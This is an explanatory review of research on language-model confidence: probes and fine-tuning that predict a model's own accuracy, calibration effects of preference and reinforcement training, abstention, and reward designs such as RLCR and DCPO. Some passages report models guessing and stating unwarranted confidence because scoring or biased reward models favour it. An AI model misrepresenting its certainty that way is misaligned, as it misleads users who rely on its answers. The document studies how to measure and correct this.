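*LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) studied what models learn from such training, using ten open models and multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without reasoning first, and the researchers took the probability a model assigned to the right option as its accuracy on that question. They then added low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights inside the network, and a linear readout at its end, and trained both to predict this accuracy before the model answered.

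Before training, the models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the readout had a correlation of 0.73 on question categories kept out of training. The adapters may not account for all of the increase, because the first figure comes from a stated percentage and the second from activations. Miao and Ungar's probe reached a correlation of 0.80 in one model, on other questions, without changing the model.

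Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with output consistency, which they calculated as

consistency = 1 − entropy of the option probabilities ÷ logarithm of the number of options

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. A model that gives four options 25% each has a consistency of 0, and one that gives them 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% has a consistency of 0.88. If the 97% option is wrong, the second model's accuracy on that question is 0.01.

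On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was high on many questions where it consistently chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The other models mostly showed the same pattern.

The difference seems to come from how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The arithmetic models' training included easy additions and harder multiplications, and their test consisted of easy multiplications. The medical models trained on subjects such as surgery and pharmacology and were tested on ophthalmology and skin diseases. When Yax and colleagues gave the arithmetic-trained models questions on science or medicine, those models' confidence also followed consistency. Across all 38,581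 test questions, the further a question was from the nearest training questions, the more closely confidence matched consistency rather than accuracy.

The correlation with consistency peaked early in training. On science and medicine, the models later learned to predict their accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly, but this did not carry over to the test topics.

Yax and colleagues describe consistency tracking as first-person metacognition, because the model reads out a property of its own state. They call accuracy tracking third-person, because the model learns how accurate it has been on particular topics, as an outside observer could. Someone studying human memory could get the same kind of knowledge from a table of question difficulties. Accuracy tracking is the better predictor where it works, but it has a weaker claim to be metacognitive access.

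A simple calculation shows why training on accuracy can produce estimates of consistency. Suppose that on each of 100 questions a model gives one option 97% and the others 1% each, and that the favored option is right on 80 of them. The average accuracy is then about 78%. A predictor that cannot distinguish the 20 errors from the rest minimizes its squared error by estimating 78% for all 100. The best estimate will usually be lower on less consistent questions, so the estimates will rise and fall with consistency.

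Yax and colleagues suggest that errors of this kind may be impossible to detect from a model's internal signals. Models learn from text that contains falsehoods, and a model may be as confident in a false claim as in a true one, so both produce the same signal. Theories that tie human confidence to self-consistency make a similar prediction about people. The suggestion also fits Lu's finding that probes failed on answers a model had confidently misjudged.

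The experiment shows only that ten fairly small models did not learn a signal for confident errors that carried over to distant topics. A model that can reason before rating its own accuracy might detect that a confident answer contradicts something else it has learned. Yax and colleagues also argue informally that no finite system can have perfect self-knowledge, because a full description of its knowledge would have to fit inside it along with the knowledge itself. This does not seem to rule out a model predicting its own accuracy, because judging one answer does not require storing such a description.

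The study cannot test whether answering questions and predicting accuracy interfere with each other. The network could no longer answer questions with the adapters switched on, and switching them off restored the original model. Its failure to answer with the adapters on is not evidence of interference, because the training never required the adapted network to keep answering.

### Teaching a model to rate its own answers

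In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth retrained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B to give an answer and a confidence figure together, with each model using the same weights for both. The training questions came from MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and TriviaQA.

They made the confidence targets in three steps:

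1. The model answered each question ten times, and the researchers recorded its most frequent answer and the share of attempts that agreed with it.
2. They replaced that share with the accuracy the model had achieved on all the questions with the same share. On MMLU-Pro, for example, 8 matching answers out of 10 might correspond to an accuracy of only 35%, and the target would then be 0.35.
3. They added a random amount of up to 0.05 in either direction, so that the model would not simply memorize a handful of values.

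The model then trained on sentences that gave its most frequent answer followed by the target confidence. The table shows how well GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence performed before and after training. For the first three question sets, the model trained on other questions from the same set. The last three sets were new to it, and for those it trained on all three training sets combined.

| Questions | AUROC | Calibration error |
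|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 → 0.68 | 0.61 → 0.05 |
| GSM8K | 0.53 → 0.76 | 0.75 → 0.04 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 → 0.83 | 0.41 → 0.08 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.23 → 0.18 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.33 → 0.20 |

The fall in calibration error on GSM8K looks larger than it would on the full set of questions. Steyvers and colleagues removed many of the questions on which all ten answers agreed, so that the confidence levels would be more evenly represented. The remaining questions were harder, with an accuracy of 23% instead of 46%. A model that states 98% every time has a calibration error of 0.75 on these questions but 0.52 on the full set. A model could also bring the error close to zero by learning to state 23% every time, so the rise in AUROC from 0.53 to 0.76 is better evidence.

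After training, the model's stated confidence was nearly as informative as the agreement between ten of its answers. The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.68 on the MMLU-Pro test questions and 0.76 on GSM8K, compared with 0.71 and 0.80 for the agreement. On TriviaQA, the trained model did slightly better than the agreement it had learned from (0.83 against 0.79), possibly because ten attempts give only a rough estimate for any one question, while training averages over many similar questions.

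Across the first three sets, accuracy changed by 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.00 to 0.03. The interval rules out an average loss of more than about half a percentage point, so discrimination improved without a noticeable loss of accuracy. A rise in accuracy also cannot explain the improvement, though it could in many comparisons between models.

Steyvers and colleagues expected accuracy to stay the same, because the answers in the training data were the model's own most frequent answers, right or wrong. Training on them does not teach the model new facts, and it discourages the model from switching to other answers. It could still change accuracy a little by making the model more consistent. Suppose a model gets one question right on 60% of its attempts and another on 30%, with a single wrong answer making up most of the rest. If training made it always give its most frequent answer,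 it would always get the first question right and the second wrong, raising its average accuracy from 45% to 50%.

The experiment therefore shows that the same weights can learn to rate answers without getting worse at answering, if the training also keeps the answers from changing. It doesn't show what confidence training would do without that protection. This may not matter much to a developer, since the protection requires only some extra sampling before training.

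Another comparison separates what the model learned from its own behaviour and what it learned from the answer key. Steyvers and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1-mini on the raw agreement between its ten answers, without converting agreement into accuracy. Its discrimination was the same as that of the version trained with the conversion, within the margin of error, but its calibration was much worse. The calibration error on GSM8K was 0.37 instead of 0.04, because the model's answers often agree even when they are wrong.

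As in the relabelling examples, converting the targets corrected the model's overall level of confidence but did not make it better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The gain in discrimination therefore required no information about which answers were right. The model learned to report how settled its answers were, the same signal that carried over to distant topics in the experiments by Yax and colleagues.

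### New subjects and a different judgement

In new subjects, AUROC rose by 0.05 on average, less than a third of the gain in familiar subjects, and calibration on TruthfulQA got worse. The training questions may have contributed, since the researchers had kept mostly questions that GPT-4.1-mini got wrong. A model that has learned to expect frequent failure could easily rate itself too low on the version of TruthfulQA they used, which has only two options per question, so even a blind guess is right half the time. This is another case in which ranking improved in a new setting while the overall level of confidence became less accurate.

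Steyvers and colleagues also trained models to choose which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. This training did not help models rate their confidence in single answers, or vice versa. It should have helped if a model had one internal sense of confidence and training only taught it to express that sense. Training GPT-4.1-mini to compare questions made it better at comparing new ones, but the AUROC of its confidence ratings in new subjects changed by −0.02, which is within the margin of error. Training it to rate single answers made its comparisons slightly worse, measured by how often it chose the question on which its ten answers had agreed more.

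The researchers conclude that the model learned two separate routines. A more modest reading is that training improved the connection between an internal signal and one form of output, and that each form needs its own connection. Both readings count against the idea that a few thousand examples give a model a general ability to judge its own accuracy.

Training on both tasks together usually worked better than training on one. In the new subjects, the AUROC of GPT-4.1-mini's ratings was 0.03 higher than after training on ratings alone, and its comparisons also improved. Llama's ratings gained about as much, but its comparisons were worse than after training on comparisons alone (0.66 against 0.69). Joint training also gave the models more examples, which may account for some of the benefit.

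### Experiments in which accuracy moved

Some methods improve a model's confidence estimates without any confidence targets. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) starts from the idea that a model should be less sure when a question has more than one meaning. For example, "John and Anna are married" may mean to each other or to other people. The researchers paired ambiguous sentences with clarified versions. For each of four kinds of ambiguity, they subtracted the average activations for the clarified sentences from those for the ambiguous ones to get a direction.

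They then trained the model on correct answers while limiting how its activations could change. If *p* is the probability that the model currently gives to the right answer, the quantity that training reduces is

(1 − *p*) × error on the answer + *p* × change in activations outside the ambiguity directions

Training mostly teaches the right answer when *p* is 0.1. At 0.9, it mostly keeps the activations where they were, but lets them move freely along the ambiguity directions.

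The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B on AmbigQA, a set of open questions that includes many ambiguous ones. Confidence here comes from token probabilities. The measure of accuracy is word overlap, which is 1 when an answer has exactly the same words as an accepted answer.

| Training | Calibration error | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.543 | 0.554 |
| Correct answers only | 0.127 | 0.628 |
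| With random directions | 0.136 | 0.614 |
| With ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.596 |

Nikas and colleagues report that their method has little or no effect on accuracy, and on these questions the answers improved. But plain training on correct answers improved them more and accounts for most of the gain in calibration. Using the ambiguity directions reduced calibration error further, but the answers improved less. The two goals might conflict slightly, or any restriction on training might slow learning, since random directions also lowered the overlap a little.

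The new training mainly improves calibration. Nikas and colleagues found that temperature scaling and similar methods also reduced calibration error substantially, though combining them with the new training often helped further. The gains were generally smaller for confidence that the models stated in words.

The clearest sign of possible interference comes from *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), which used a method similar to that of Steyvers and colleagues on a much smaller model, Gemma 3 4B. The model answered each question ten times and was trained to state a confidence that reflected how much its answers agreed. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than its token probabilities did (AUROC 0.774 versus 0.701), but its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 57.2% to 49.7%.

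The agreement between the ten answers had an AUROC of 0.999 in this test. Steyvers and colleagues found only 0.71 to 0.80 for the same kind of signal, so the test may not be typical. The paper calculates that the trained model recovered 77.5% of the available discrimination, but that treats an AUROC of zero as the baseline. With a baseline of 0.5, which is chance, the share is about 55%.

To check that the model had learned to judge its answers, the researchers trained another copy on the same answers but shuffled the confidence targets among the questions. That copy's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.501). This suggests that the first copy learned to tell them apart from its confidence targets, and that the ability was not a side effect of retraining or of lower accuracy.

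This does not settle why accuracy fell. Learning to judge answers may have displaced some of the model's ability to produce correct ones, or retraining may have disturbed its answers for unrelated reasons. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* proposes a cleaner experiment, in which the model learns to repeat word for word the answer it would have given before training, then add a confidence figure. Running this experiment with both real and shuffled confidence targets would test the two explanations directly. If the model trained on real targets lost more accuracy than the one trained on shuffled targets, the extra loss would be due to learning to judge.

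## What training for correct answers does to confidence

Developers routinely train models to answer correctly but much more rarely train them to rate how likely their answers are to be right. If answer training does harm these confidence ratings, it may have only raised their overall level, which relabelling can correct. Relabelling cannot help if the training has reduced discrimination, which is how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones.

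### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because the usual way of scoring them rewards it. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a chance *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and saying "I don't know" earns none, so guessing never scores lower. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has about one chance in 365 of being right.

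A penalty for errors changes this. Under the exam marking described earlier, in which a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, answering pays only if *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 50% the penalty is 1 point, and for 90% it is 9. (The paper gives 2 points for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the confidence threshold for answering in their instructions. A model that can judge its own chance of being right could then do well at every threshold. If the threshold is hidden, whether a model scores better by answering more questions or by declining more depends on the threshold. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit at most.

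These benchmarks influence training indirectly, because developers want high scores. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards builds the same scoring directly into training, through its automatic check of each answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) calls the resulting incentive to guess a key limitation of the method.

The argument predicts what a model will output, but not whether the model can tell which of its answers are likely to be right. A student who fills in every blank on an exam may still know which answers were guesses. DeepSeek-V3 expressed no doubt in any of its answers about the birthday, but asking three times revealed uncertainty because the dates differed.

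### What preference training changed

Concern about overconfidence began with an earlier kind of training, based on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses the reward model scores highly.

The best-known evidence is OpenAI's 2023 chart of GPT-4's calibration, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. It uses the probabilities GPT-4 gave to options A to D on multiple-choice questions. Calibration error rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. The chart does not show whether discrimination changed, so temperature scaling might have been enough to correct the calibration.

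In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) examined reward models as a possible cause of overconfidence. They gave each reward model two copies of the same response, one with a confidence score of 7 to 10 added and one with a score of 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave the confident copy a higher reward, even when people had rejected the response. A language model trained on such rewards could therefore earn more reward by stating high confidence in every answer.

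They then trained two versions of Llama3-8B with preference rewards. One used ordinary prompts. For the other, a quarter of the single-turn prompts also asked for a confidence score, so the reward model scored the stated confidence along with the answer. The table shows their results averaged over six question sets and two prompt styles.

| Llama3-8B | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
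| Before preference training | 54.9% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| After, ordinary prompts | 59.2% | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| After, some prompts asking for confidence | 58.8% | 0.40 | 0.52 |

In Leng and colleagues' results for Llama, ordinary preference training mostly improved calibration, although they write that it made calibration worse. Calibration error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons, and average discrimination stayed the same. Discrimination fell only when the reward model's bias could act directly on the stated confidence, and it had little room to fall because, at 0.56, it was already close to chance. The changes in their other model, Mistral-7B, were smaller.

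Later work has confirmed that preference training can harm calibration. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found the worst calibration in models trained by direct preference optimization, which learns from preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Further fine-tuning aimed at calibration reduced the error.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measured output consistency in models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, treating answers with the same meaning as identical. Base models, which have had only their initial training on text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models with further training were not reliably calibrated, and neither were base models that reasoned before answering.

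Their explanation starts from the aim of initial training, which is to give high probability to the text that comes next. If a model gives its top answers 70% probability but they are right only 60% of the time, moving some probability to other answers would improve its predictions, so training tends to remove the mismatch. To make this correction, the model must be able to predict from the question alone how likely it is to give each answer. That is harder when the answer depends on reasoning it has not yet done.

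### Why probability concentrates on one answer

A reward for correctness alone does not preserve this match between probability and accuracy. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives one answer 60% probability and another 40% on a certain kind of question, so the answers are right 60% and 40% of the time. If it samples its answers, it is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If it always gives the first answer, it is right 60% of the time. Raising the first answer's probability to 100% therefore increases the average reward, even though the model has learned nothing new about which answer is right.

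If this happened on every question, all the model's answers would have a probability of 100%, so its token-probability confidence would have an AUROC of 0.5, like System A's.

Ma and colleagues also try to prove that rewarding only correctness leads to this kind of concentration. For a single question, the expected reward equals the total probability the model gives correct responses. This total is linear in the probabilities, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the space of distributions, where one correct response has probability 1. They state that every optimum has this form.

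Their appendix shows that this claim is too strong. If a question has three correct responses, a model also earns the full reward by giving each a probability of one third. The proof shows only that the reward permits a model to put all its probability on one response. A model that does so is also not overconfident if that response is correct.

Ma and colleagues argue that concentration leads to overconfidence because a small change to a question can change the right answer while barely changing the model's probabilities. The model would then be nearly certain of a wrong response. This is plausible, but they do not prove that it happens. The 60–40 example gives a stronger reason to expect overconfidence, because the model earns less in that example if it spreads its probability.

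Developers can limit concentration by adding a penalty for moving away from the original model. Ma and colleagues set this penalty to zero, so their results may show a stronger effect than a run with the penalty would.

### A run that rewarded only correct answers

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on mathematics problems for about 120 steps with its thinking mode off. The model sampled eight responses to each problem. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, as we would expect from concentration.

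Their measure of overconfidence, the part of calibration error that comes from bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. In the text, they attribute these figures to AIME24, a set of competition problems, but the figures match the averages over five sets of mathematics problems. On AIME24 alone, the measure rose from 0.431 to 0.505.

The table shows how the averages over all five sets changed.

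| Confidence signal | Accuracy | Calibration error | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.263 | 0.312 → 0.362 | 0.776 → 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.426 → 0.363 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

Two of these averages differ from those Ma and colleagues report. They give 0.248 for the final calibration error of token probabilities and 0.796 for the initial AUROC, but neither figure is consistent with their results for the individual sets.

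The rise in overconfidence is weaker evidence than it appears. By the paper's definition, the overconfident part of calibration error cannot be larger than the total, yet the final figures are 0.362 for the overconfident part and 0.263 for the total. The first figure may be an average over only the overconfident answers. The confidence of 0.98 must also come from different answers or a different calculation than the total calibration error, because an average confidence of 98% with an accuracy of 60% implies a calibration error of at least 0.37.

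Calibration error fell for both signals on all five sets, and in nine of ten comparisons on two other models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. Ma and colleagues point out that calibration error can fall simply because accuracy rises. For example, a model that always states 98% confidence has a calibration error of 0.49 when it is right 49% of the time and 0.38 when it is right 60% of the time.

### Whether discrimination fell

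The concentration argument applies only to the probabilities of responses. A reward for correctness does not depend on stated confidence, and the training prompts in this run did not ask for it. Stated confidence nonetheless became less overconfident by Ma and colleagues' measure, but its AUROC fell on all five sets and ended close to chance. The AUROC of token probabilities fell on four of the five sets, and by less.

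In mathematics, more than the level of confidence changed. The higher accuracy does not explain this, since a more accurate system can usually reach a higher AUROC. But this was a single run, and two of the five sets have only 30 problems each.

A similar run on programming tasks had the opposite result. AUROC rose on all three sets of tasks, from 0.634 to 0.693, from 0.659 to 0.788 and from 0.802 to 0.821. Accuracy also rose on all three. Training for correct answers therefore does not always reduce discrimination, even with the same model and algorithm.

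A lower AUROC can also have a harmless cause. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right with high confidence, 25 wrong with high confidence and 25 wrong with low confidence. Its AUROC is 0.75. Training then teaches it to answer the 25 low-confidence questions correctly and with high confidence. Accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, but AUROC falls to 0.5 because every answer now has high confidence.

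The model in this example is no worse at detecting its remaining errors, because it never detected them. A user who relied only on its confident answers used to get 50 right and 25 wrong, and now gets 75 right and 25 wrong. Researchers could rule out this explanation for the mathematics results by comparing discrimination only on problems that the model got right both before and after training, or wrong both times.

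Ma and colleagues also argue that the training distorted the model's internal representations as well as its outputs. Their evidence is that a small classifier, trained after the run to predict correctness, had an average AUROC of only 0.575. However, the classifier received token probabilities, not activations, and it did worse than the model's ordinary token-probability score (0.749). The result probably reflects a poor classifier. Fitting a correctness probe before and after training would be a better test.

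### Abstention after reasoning training

If a model learns that guessing never scores worse than not answering, it should say "I don't know" less often. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested models with and without reasoning training on a set of factual questions. They counted the questions each model left unanswered, and measured accuracy and calibration on the questions that the models being compared had all attempted.

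| Model | Unanswered | Accuracy, shared questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| After imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| Reinforcement-learning version | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| After imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| Reinforcement-learning version | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
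| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

All the reasoning models abstained far less. But in both Qwen families, the drop was already present in the versions trained to imitate the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The versions trained with reinforcement learning abstained about as rarely and were slightly better calibrated. A model can therefore learn to abstain less by copying a model that rarely abstains, even if it is never rewarded for guessing.

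DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest case of stated confidence becoming better calibrated. Its accuracy on the shared questions was 7 percentage points higher than DeepSeek-V3's, and its calibration error was 18 points lower, so higher accuracy alone cannot explain the improvement. If both models were overconfident at every level, average confidence fell from about 77% in V3 to about 66% in R1. The two models differ in more than one stage of training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, but it is evidence against the view that training for correct answers always makes models state higher confidence.

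DeepSeek-R1 also attempted about 400 more questions than DeepSeek-V3, and Tu and colleagues report only modest accuracy on such newly attempted questions. Their figures do not show whether DeepSeek-R1 had become worse at predicting which questions it would get wrong or just had a lower threshold for answering.

If training gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and *r* for "I don't know", a model scores higher on average by answering only when its chance of being right is above *r*. Kalai and colleagues would set the same threshold with a penalty for wrong answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate values of *r* substantially reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

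*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave "I don't know" the same reward as a right answer. A model could get the maximum reward by never answering, so the method relies on a penalty for moving away from the original model. Qwen3-8B rarely abstained before this training. Afterwards, it declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and its accuracy on the ones it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Assuming the original model attempted every question and its answers did not otherwise change, the trained model withheld about two-thirds of the wrong answers and a fifth of the right ones.

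Qwen3-8B was therefore able to learn which questions to decline, even though it had earlier tended not to abstain. The experiment cannot show whether the new reward taught the model to use self-knowledge it already had or to recognize the kinds of question it usually gets wrong.

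## Training correct answers and confidence together

Rewarding a model only for right answers does little to make its stated confidence accurate, so several research groups have tried rewarding accurate confidence in the same training run. With a well-chosen reward, giving a worse answer never increases the model's reward. Training could still make answers worse in practice, for example if the confidence reward adds noise to the training signal for correct answers. Published experiments have produced conflicting results on whether answers get worse.

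### How group-based training compares answers

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant of it. For each question, the algorithm goes through four steps:

1. The model samples a group of responses, often 8 or 32.
2. A program gives each response a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. The standard version then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The result is the response's advantage.
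4. The algorithm makes every token of a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and 3 of 8 responses are right. The average score is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each right response has an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.77. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

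Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a reward that scores confidence also affects what the model learns about answering. The table shows this for four responses to one question, with advantages that are not divided by the standard deviation. The combined reward is one point for a right answer minus the Brier penalty.

| Response | Advantage, correctness only | Advantage, combined reward |
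|---|---|---|
| Right, 90% confident | +0.50 | +0.75 |
| Right, 60% confident | +0.50 | +0.60 |
| Wrong, 90% confident | −0.50 | −1.06 |
| Wrong, 20% confident | −0.50 | −0.29 |

Under the combined reward, the algorithm discourages the reasoning in the confident wrong response almost four times as strongly as that in the cautious one, although both led to wrong answers. If all four responses are wrong, one with 90% confidence and three with 20%, correctness-only training would make no update from this question. The combined reward gives each cautious response an advantage of +0.19, which makes its wrong reasoning more likely. This does not necessarily lower accuracy in the long run, because a right response would have received a higher reward than any of them. But part of each update to the answer tokens does not depend on whether the answer was right.

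### The experiments with RLCR

Damani and colleagues use the name "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards" (RLCR) for training on this combined reward. They trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence score.

They trained one model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but for two-thirds of the questions the researchers had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so that the model would often have reason to doubt its answer. They trained another model on 15,000 mathematics problems. For comparison, they trained models on the same questions with a reward for correctness alone.

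| Trained on | Tested on | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
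| Mathematics | Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | Five other sets | Correctness only | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Five other sets | RLCR | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy on the kinds of question used in training. The gap on HotpotQA was nine of 1,000 test questions, which could easily be due to chance. In their conference abstract, Damani and colleagues report "no loss in accuracy" on new kinds of question too. That holds for the model trained on HotpotQA, which scored 2.3 points higher on them than its correctness-only counterpart, but the model trained on mathematics scored 1.6 points lower than its counterpart.

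RLCR improved both the calibration and the discrimination of stated confidence. The comparison somewhat favours RLCR, because the correctness-only models had not been trained to state their confidence. The researchers got it by adding a request for it to the end of each response. On HotpotQA, the probability that the correctness-only model gave to the words of its answer had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence. On that dataset, RLCR may mainly have taught the model to state information already contained in its token probabilities. On mathematics and new kinds of question, RLCR's stated confidence was clearly better than the correctness-only model's answer probabilities.

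The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to write an analysis lowered its error from 0.37 to 0.34.

Better confidence estimates can also help choose answers. When the model answers a question several times, weighting each answer's vote by its stated confidence gives higher accuracy than an unweighted vote. The confidence figures were still not fully coherent. When only one answer can be right, a model's confidence in different answers should add up to no more than 100%. RLCR's totals were close to this limit on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on new kinds of question.

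### A comparison in which accuracy fell

Ma and colleagues ran RLCR as a baseline for their own method and found it less accurate than correctness-only training. They used both methods to train Qwen3-8B on the DeepScaleR collection of mathematics problems. On average over five test sets, correctness-only training reached 60.4% accuracy and RLCR 56.5%.

The size of this gap depends on the prompt. The correctness-only model scored 60.4% when the prompts did not ask for confidence, but 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence, only 0.9 points more than RLCR. In that second comparison, RLCR was ahead on three of the five sets and behind on the two AIME competition sets, which have only 30 problems each. The 60.4% is still the fairer figure to compare RLCR against, since a developer could let the correctness-only model answer first and ask about confidence afterwards.

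RLCR was also behind on all three sets of programming tasks and in all ten comparisons using two other models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. Chance results on a few competition problems are therefore unlikely to explain the deficit.

### Separate rewards for answer and confidence

Ma and colleagues attribute the loss to a conflict between the two goals. Their proof of that conflict has a gap, but their remedy, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), does not depend on the proof. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. DCPO rewards the two parts separately and computes an advantage for each by comparing its reward with the group's average for that part. It masks the updates so that the answer's advantage applies only to the tokens before the marker and the confidence's advantage only to those after it.

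In the earlier example with four wrong responses, this would adjust only the confidence figures, not the reasoning, so training would no longer reinforce the mistakes in the cautious responses.

DCPO also changes the target for confidence to the midpoint between the response's own outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the average outcome of the group of responses that GRPO samples for each question. A single outcome is a noisy estimate of how likely the model is to be right. If the model is right on 60% of its attempts, one outcome has a standard deviation of 0.49, while the average of eight has a standard deviation of 0.17. The group average needs no extra sampling, but it is the same for every response to a question, so the model can't learn from it alone to tell its good attempts from its bad ones. DCPO includes each response's own outcome for this reason.

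| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Correctness only, asked for confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separation of the two parts | 57.3% | 0.258 |
| DCPO, target is the group's accuracy | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| DCPO, target is the response's own outcome | 58.7% | 0.138 |

DCPO matched the best accuracy of correctness-only training and beat RLCR's by 4.3 points. Ma and colleagues highlight a fall in calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128, measured from the untrained model. RLCR achieved nearly all of that reduction too. DCPO's advantage over RLCR was clearer in discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.861 against 0.782 on MATH-500, the largest of the test sets.

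The version without separation is the most useful comparison because it changes only one thing. It lost 3.5 points of accuracy, about as much as RLCR did, so a shared reward seems to have caused most of the loss in this setup.

The last row is harder to explain. The mask keeps the confidence reward away from the answer tokens, so the choice of confidence target should hardly affect accuracy. Yet accuracy was 2.1 points lower when the target was the response's own outcome. Updates to the confidence tokens may disturb the answers through shared weights. Ma and colleagues found that the size of the updates fluctuated more in RLCR and in this version of DCPO, which would be consistent with that explanation. The other possibility is that two training runs can differ by two points by chance, in which case a gap of four points is weaker evidence of a real difference.

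### Why the results disagree

The experiments differ in several ways that might matter. Damani and colleagues started from a base model, while Ma and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, which had already had extensive training in reasoning. Ma and colleagues also sampled 8 responses per question instead of 32, which gives a rougher average, and used different training questions.

Damani and colleagues also left out the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, while Ma and colleagues describe an algorithm that includes it and mention no exception for RLCR. Suppose all eight responses to a question are right, four with 95% confidence and four with 99%. Their combined rewards are 0.9975 and 0.9999. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns this difference into advantages of −1 and +1, the same as four wrong and four right answers would get under correctness-only training. The algorithm would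 then discourage the reasoning in the less confident responses, and reinforce the reasoning in the others, as strongly as if half the answers had been wrong.

A rerun by Wang and colleagues shows that most of these explanations are insufficient on their own. They also trained Qwen3-8B on DeepScaleR, and the algorithm they describe also divides by the standard deviation. On eight sets of mathematics problems, correctness-only training reached 64.2%, RLCR 65.3% and DCPO 64.7%. On eight sets of other questions, the three methods were within 0.2 points of each other.

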